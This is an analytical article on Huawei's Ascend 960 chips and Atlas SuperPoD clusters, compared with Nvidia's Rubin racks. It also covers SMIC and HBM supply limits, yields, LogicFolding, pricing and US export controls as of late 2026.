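To make its clusters more reliable, Huawei uses optical links that Xu said can detect a fault and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds, without affecting software. The company claims 99.8% availability for the 960E, or about 17 hours of downtime a year. A 100,000-chip cluster needs 25 of these machines, and if they fail independently, all 25 would be up about 95% of the time. In a 512,000-chip cluster, all 125 machines would be up about 78% of the time. A lab would need spare machines, or software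 that can keep running when some are down.

### Against Nvidia's racks

Nvidia's systems link fewer, faster chips than Huawei's. Its 2026 system puts 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack, connected by copper. It announced a rack with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs for 2027, but that system may be delayed to 2028 and have much less memory.

| | Linked chips | FP8 speed | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
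| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.26 EFLOPS | 21 TB | 1.4 PB/s | 0.18 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra rack, 2025 plan | 144 | 5 EFLOPS | 144 TB | 4.6 PB/s | 0.6 MW |
| Atlas 950 as shown | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | 98 TB | 4.1 PB/s | 0.7 MW (estimate) |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | 1,180 TB | 39 PB/s | 6.3 MW (estimate) |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB | 124–149 PB/s | 24 MW (estimate) |

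The Huawei power estimates assume the Atlas 350's efficiency and cover only the chips, while the figure for the Rubin rack includes its share of the data center.

In 2025 Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 rack, then called the NVL144 because Nvidia counted each GPU's two dies separately. He was comparing 8,192 Huawei chips in 160 cabinets with a single Nvidia rack. The 1,024-chip machine that Huawei showed in July is slightly slower than one Rubin rack in FP8, though it has almost five times the memory. Xu also said the Atlas 950 would beat Nvidia's 2027 rack on every measure, but that too holds only for the full-size version.

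The 960E matches about 6.5 Rubin racks in FP8 speed, 28 in memory bandwidth and 57 in memory capacity. Those 6.5 racks would need about 1.2 MW, less than a fifth of the 960E's estimated power use. An operator with cheap power and no access to Rubins might accept the higher power use for training.

Huawei's machine also connects far more chips with its fastest links. Training a model with 10 trillion parameters takes about 160 TB of memory, which would fill eight Rubin racks but only a seventh of a 960E. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data several times more slowly between racks than within one.

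The value of a larger group depends on how the chips exchange data. Liao himself says that the most frequent exchanges take place in small groups, and that those between large groups are rare enough to use a slower network. The case for a 4,096-chip group is strongest for mixture-of-experts models, which constantly send tokens to experts on other chips and back. If a lab can keep that traffic among 72 GPUs, or overlap it with computation, Huawei's larger group offers much less of an advantage.

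## Production, supply and export controls up to December 2026

Memory is probably the tightest limit on how many Ascend 960s Huawei can make. A single Atlas 960E needs 4,096 chips with a total of about 1,180 TB of HBM, the same amount as 12,000 of the 950DT chips in Huawei's current products.

### Processor dies, memory and packaging

An Ascend chip is a package of processor dies and memory dies. In most AI chips, an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring, connects the two.

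SMIC makes the processor dies. Epoch AI expects it to make the 960 on N+3, the same 7-nanometre-class process as the 950. Because the transistors would be no smaller, doubling the chip's speed would take roughly twice the silicon, unless Huawei also raises the clock speed or improves the design. The 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, so the 960 may need four dies of that size or two much larger ones.

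Large dies waste more of each wafer because a single defect can ruin a whole die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of a process's 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of its 800 mm² dies would. The same arithmetic gives yields of about 35% for the 950's dies and 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² dies. Actual yields should be higher, since Huawei can sell dies with some faulty cores. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and the move to SMIC probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

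Opinions differ on whether SMIC has enough capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's phone chips need the same wafers as Ascend, as do the AI chips of its rival Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 of them in 2026. SemiAnalysis was more optimistic in 2025, forecasting that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend would need at most 20,000.

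A rough calculation favors SemiAnalysis. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies. If 35% work, that leaves about 49 dies, enough for about 25 chips, so making a million chips a year would take some 3,300 wafers a month. However, SMIC's N+3 lines are only part of the capacity in the forecast. Huawei is also expanding its own factories, which could rival SMIC's capacity, according to The Decoder.

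Memory is scarcer. In December 2024 the US government restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM that foreign companies make with American technology (すまほん!!, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026). By then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, most of them probably for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, which have only begun to make HBM in quantity.

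CXMT's limits may already have affected the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version has four stacks of eight memory dies and the 144 GB version four stacks of twelve, and that CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing the eight-die stacks. With the same dies, the 960DT would need eight stacks of twelve to reach 288 GB. If twelve-die stacks are still scarce in 2027, Huawei could sell a lower-memory version first, as it did with the 950DT. Eight stacks of eight dies would give 192 GB.

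Huawei is also working on a different way to build HBM. The draft program of ISSCC 2027, a chip conference in February, lists a Huawei paper on custom HBM that matches the five-layer design 中财网 described. The paper's title also mentions memory controllers, so one of the five layers may hold control circuits instead of memory. The title doesn't mention the 960, and a conference paper is weak evidence that a factory can make the memory in volume.

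The 960PR may avoid the HBM shortage. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI suspects it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones. In a purported photo of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities. If the 960PR uses similar memory, its output will depend more on SMIC.

Huawei hasn't named the company that packages its chips. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, citing the experience of three large firms, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, but doesn't link any of them to Ascend. Bigger packages are harder to assemble. If each die or memory stack had a 98% chance of being attached correctly, a package with two dies and four stacks would succeed 89% of the time, and one with four dies and eight stacks 78%. Each failure can also waste good memory.

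### How many Ascends Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on how many chips of each type the available memory could support.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | low-cost memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
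| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The 950PR figure comes from a Tom's Hardware report of Huawei's shipping plan. The smuggling figures are the least reliable, because Epoch AI derived them from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors and calls them highly speculative. The total is consistent with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026.

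Bloomberg gave a lower number in 2025, reporting that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. Huawei may have raised its plans since then, particularly for the 950PR, which doesn't need scarce HBM.

Huawei's expected revenue gives a partial check on these estimates. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, an average of $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving about $4,700 for each of the other chips. That seems low for a 910C or 950PR, so the output estimate or the assumed price may be too high.

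Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia. It used the roadmap speed for the 950 chips, but at the lower speeds of the cards and servers on sale, Huawei's total would be closer to 800,000.

Epoch AI also projects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, but that figure counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. It is a poor forecast of Huawei's total output because it excludes chips that use smuggled memory or the low-cost memory in the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's chips in 2026.

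A rough calculation from Epoch AI's assumptions suggests that Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM to make about 800,000 950DTs with 96 GB each in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't give a number of chips for that year. It uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 70% as rivals buy more, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. If production rises evenly within each year, Huawei would have about 3.3 times as much Chinese HBM for its 2027 chips as for its 2026 chips. Better manufacturing yields or smuggled memory would raise the number of chips.

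### Why an earlier launch adds little computing power

The same memory would supply far fewer 960DTs, because each has three times as much as a 96 GB 950DT. The table divides the rough 2027 supply among different chips. The last row shows the hypothetical version with shorter stacks.

| Chip | Number of chips | Total FP8 speed | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 96 GB | 800,000 | 740 EFLOPS | 3,200 PB/s |
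| 950DT, 144 GB | 530,000 | 550 EFLOPS | 2,100 PB/s |
| 960DT, 288 GB | 270,000 | 530 EFLOPS | 2,600 PB/s |
| 960DT, 192 GB (hypothetical) | 400,000 | 800 EFLOPS | 3,800 PB/s |

If Huawei switched all its Chinese HBM from 96 GB 950DTs to full 960DTs, each chip would be better and customers would need fewer servers and links. But the chips' total FP8 speed would fall by more than a quarter, leaving China with less computing power overall. Only the 192 GB version would improve on the 950DT in both columns, and its lead in FP8 would be small.

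Accounting for processor wafers doesn't change this much. If a 960 needs twice the silicon of a 950 for twice the speed, a wafer of either chip provides about the same total speed. The exception is the 960PR's FP4 speed, which Huawei plans to make four times the 950PR's. If the 960PR doesn't need HBM, it could add more to China's computing power than the 960DT, though only from the third quarter and mainly for prefill.

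The long production cycle also limits supply in early 2027. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Production of chips ready in March 2027 would have started around July 2026, before Huawei announced the new date. Any extra wafers SMIC starts in December 2026 would become finished chips around August 2027.

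TrendForce reported that, before the launch date changed, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the 960 to launch in late 2027 but not to be widely available until 2028. An earlier launch lets labs adapt their software sooner. As of early December 2026, Huawei had not published production targets for either 960 chip.

The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) that some experts see the smaller size of the 960 SuperPoD as another sign that Huawei's production capacity and HBM supply are limited. The size is weak evidence of a shortage, because a customer can still buy several machines and the difficulty of connecting so many chips would explain it equally well.

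### LogicFolding

In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, presented LogicFolding, a way to stack layers of processor circuits. Ordinary chips have a single layer of transistors. Huawei splits a block of circuits across two dies and bonds them face to face, so some signals travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long path across the chip. Shorter paths allow higher clock speeds and need fewer buffers, circuits that boost a signal along a long wire.

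Stacking also fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them, which SMIC struggles to do. Huawei wants to stack two 5-nanometre-class dies to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Even if Huawei succeeds, Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to use more power and cost more than a real 1.4-nanometre chip.

The first LogicFolding product is a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei uses it in the Mate 90 series and the folding Mate XT 2, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026). Huawei reports that LogicFolding raised transistor density by 54%, cut power use by 41% and increased peak clock speed by 13%. Two complete layers would have doubled the density, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei stacked only the most critical parts.

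The power and speed gains don't occur together. Huawei measured the power saving by running the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's power use rises roughly with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so those settings alone would cut power use by about 39%. Stacking supposedly lets the new chip do the same work at the lower settings, but that claim depends on Huawei's own definition of equal performance.

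No evidence links LogicFolding to the Ascend 960. Epoch AI's account of the roadmap lists no stacked logic in the 950, 960, 970 or 980, and the first Ascend to use it is the 990 in 2030. People may connect LogicFolding with the 960 because some news reports credit the chip's gains to Huawei's "tau law", a broad program to cut the time that computers spend moving and processing data. The program includes LogicFolding, but it also covers software and the links between chips.

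Sceptics doubt that a method for phone chips will soon work for AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks would work if the dies were the size of a phone chip, but only about 1% would if they were 800 mm², before counting bonding failures. Heat is another obstacle, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other.

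Huawei has some advantages here. It sells tens of millions of phones a year, which gives its factories a lot of practice. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in its storage chips, and US export rules don't cover much of the equipment. Epoch AI expects the controls to matter more once Huawei needs better yields or three or more layers.

### Orders, prices and exports

In September 2026, Xu said that Huawei did not have enough capacity to meet demand even in China, LiveNews.co.nz reports. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told journalists in October that phones and Ascends share China's scarce advanced capacity. He said supply was tight but generally sufficient for the company's phones.

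Older chips were scarce too. The 910C had sold out in China by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Around the same time, Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply, The Straits Times reported in September.

The price increase makes the 950DT much less competitive on cost. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, both chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If the $20,000 figure predates the increase, a 950DT now costs about $32,000 and offers 38% less bandwidth per dollar than the B300. But Chinese buyers can't switch to the B300, because Nvidia can't sell it to them.

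DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's own 256,000-chip SuperCluster would take another 80%. Unless the two projects overlap, they need more chips than that estimate, so deliveries will probably run well into 2027. Huawei would then have to divide its HBM between the 960DT and unfilled orders for the 950DT.

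Exports will stay small for now. Xu said Huawei had no plans for a full international launch, and the company supplies limited numbers of chips to several countries with strong demand. The new computing center for foreign customers in southern China lets Huawei serve others without shipping them chips. Huawei also leads a government-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, and Bloomberg reported that it was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

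### US rules and Chinese policy

US rules allow Nvidia to sell the H200 in China but not its Blackwell chips. The US government blocked sales of the weaker H20 for part of 2025, then agreed at the end of that year to let Nvidia sell the H200. By then, Chinese officials had begun pushing companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia later reported that it had started shipping small numbers of H200s to the region, which made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

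American permission therefore hasn't restored Nvidia's sales. The H200 would still be useful to Chinese labs, since its FP8 speed is about twice the 950DT's and its software is more mature. Liang writes that domestic chips can't fully replace it. Chinese policy gives Huawei time to improve its chips and software, but it deprives Chinese labs of computing power they could otherwise buy now. Smugglers also bring some of Nvidia's best chips into China, in modest quantities according to Bloomberg.

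Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

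Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). The effect depends on how many licenses the US government grants. Labs that lose rented Nvidia chips will also want more Ascends, which would lengthen the wait for the 950DT and later the 960DT.

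On 3 December, members of Congress were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Tighter limits on Nvidia's chips would increase demand for Ascends but wouldn't help Huawei make more of them. Limits on memory or chipmaking equipment would directly affect Huawei's output.

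### Whether Ascend outsells Nvidia in China

Xu said in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, citing data Huawei had collected. He gave no figures and said Nvidia's market share was hard to measure.

Nvidia's statements support him. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). He has also said that its share has since fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang has a motive to stress the loss because he wants looser export rules, but Nvidia's financial results are consistent with his account. Huawei's expected $12 billion a year is about $3 billion a quarter. Less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue could match that only if the total were over $300 billion a quarter, several times its actual level.

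Analysts expect domestic AI chips to supply 90% of the Chinese market, with Huawei and Cambricon benefiting most, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

These figures cover new sales in China and exclude smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought in earlier years. Huawei can therefore lead in sales while Chinese labs still train most of their largest models on Nvidia hardware.
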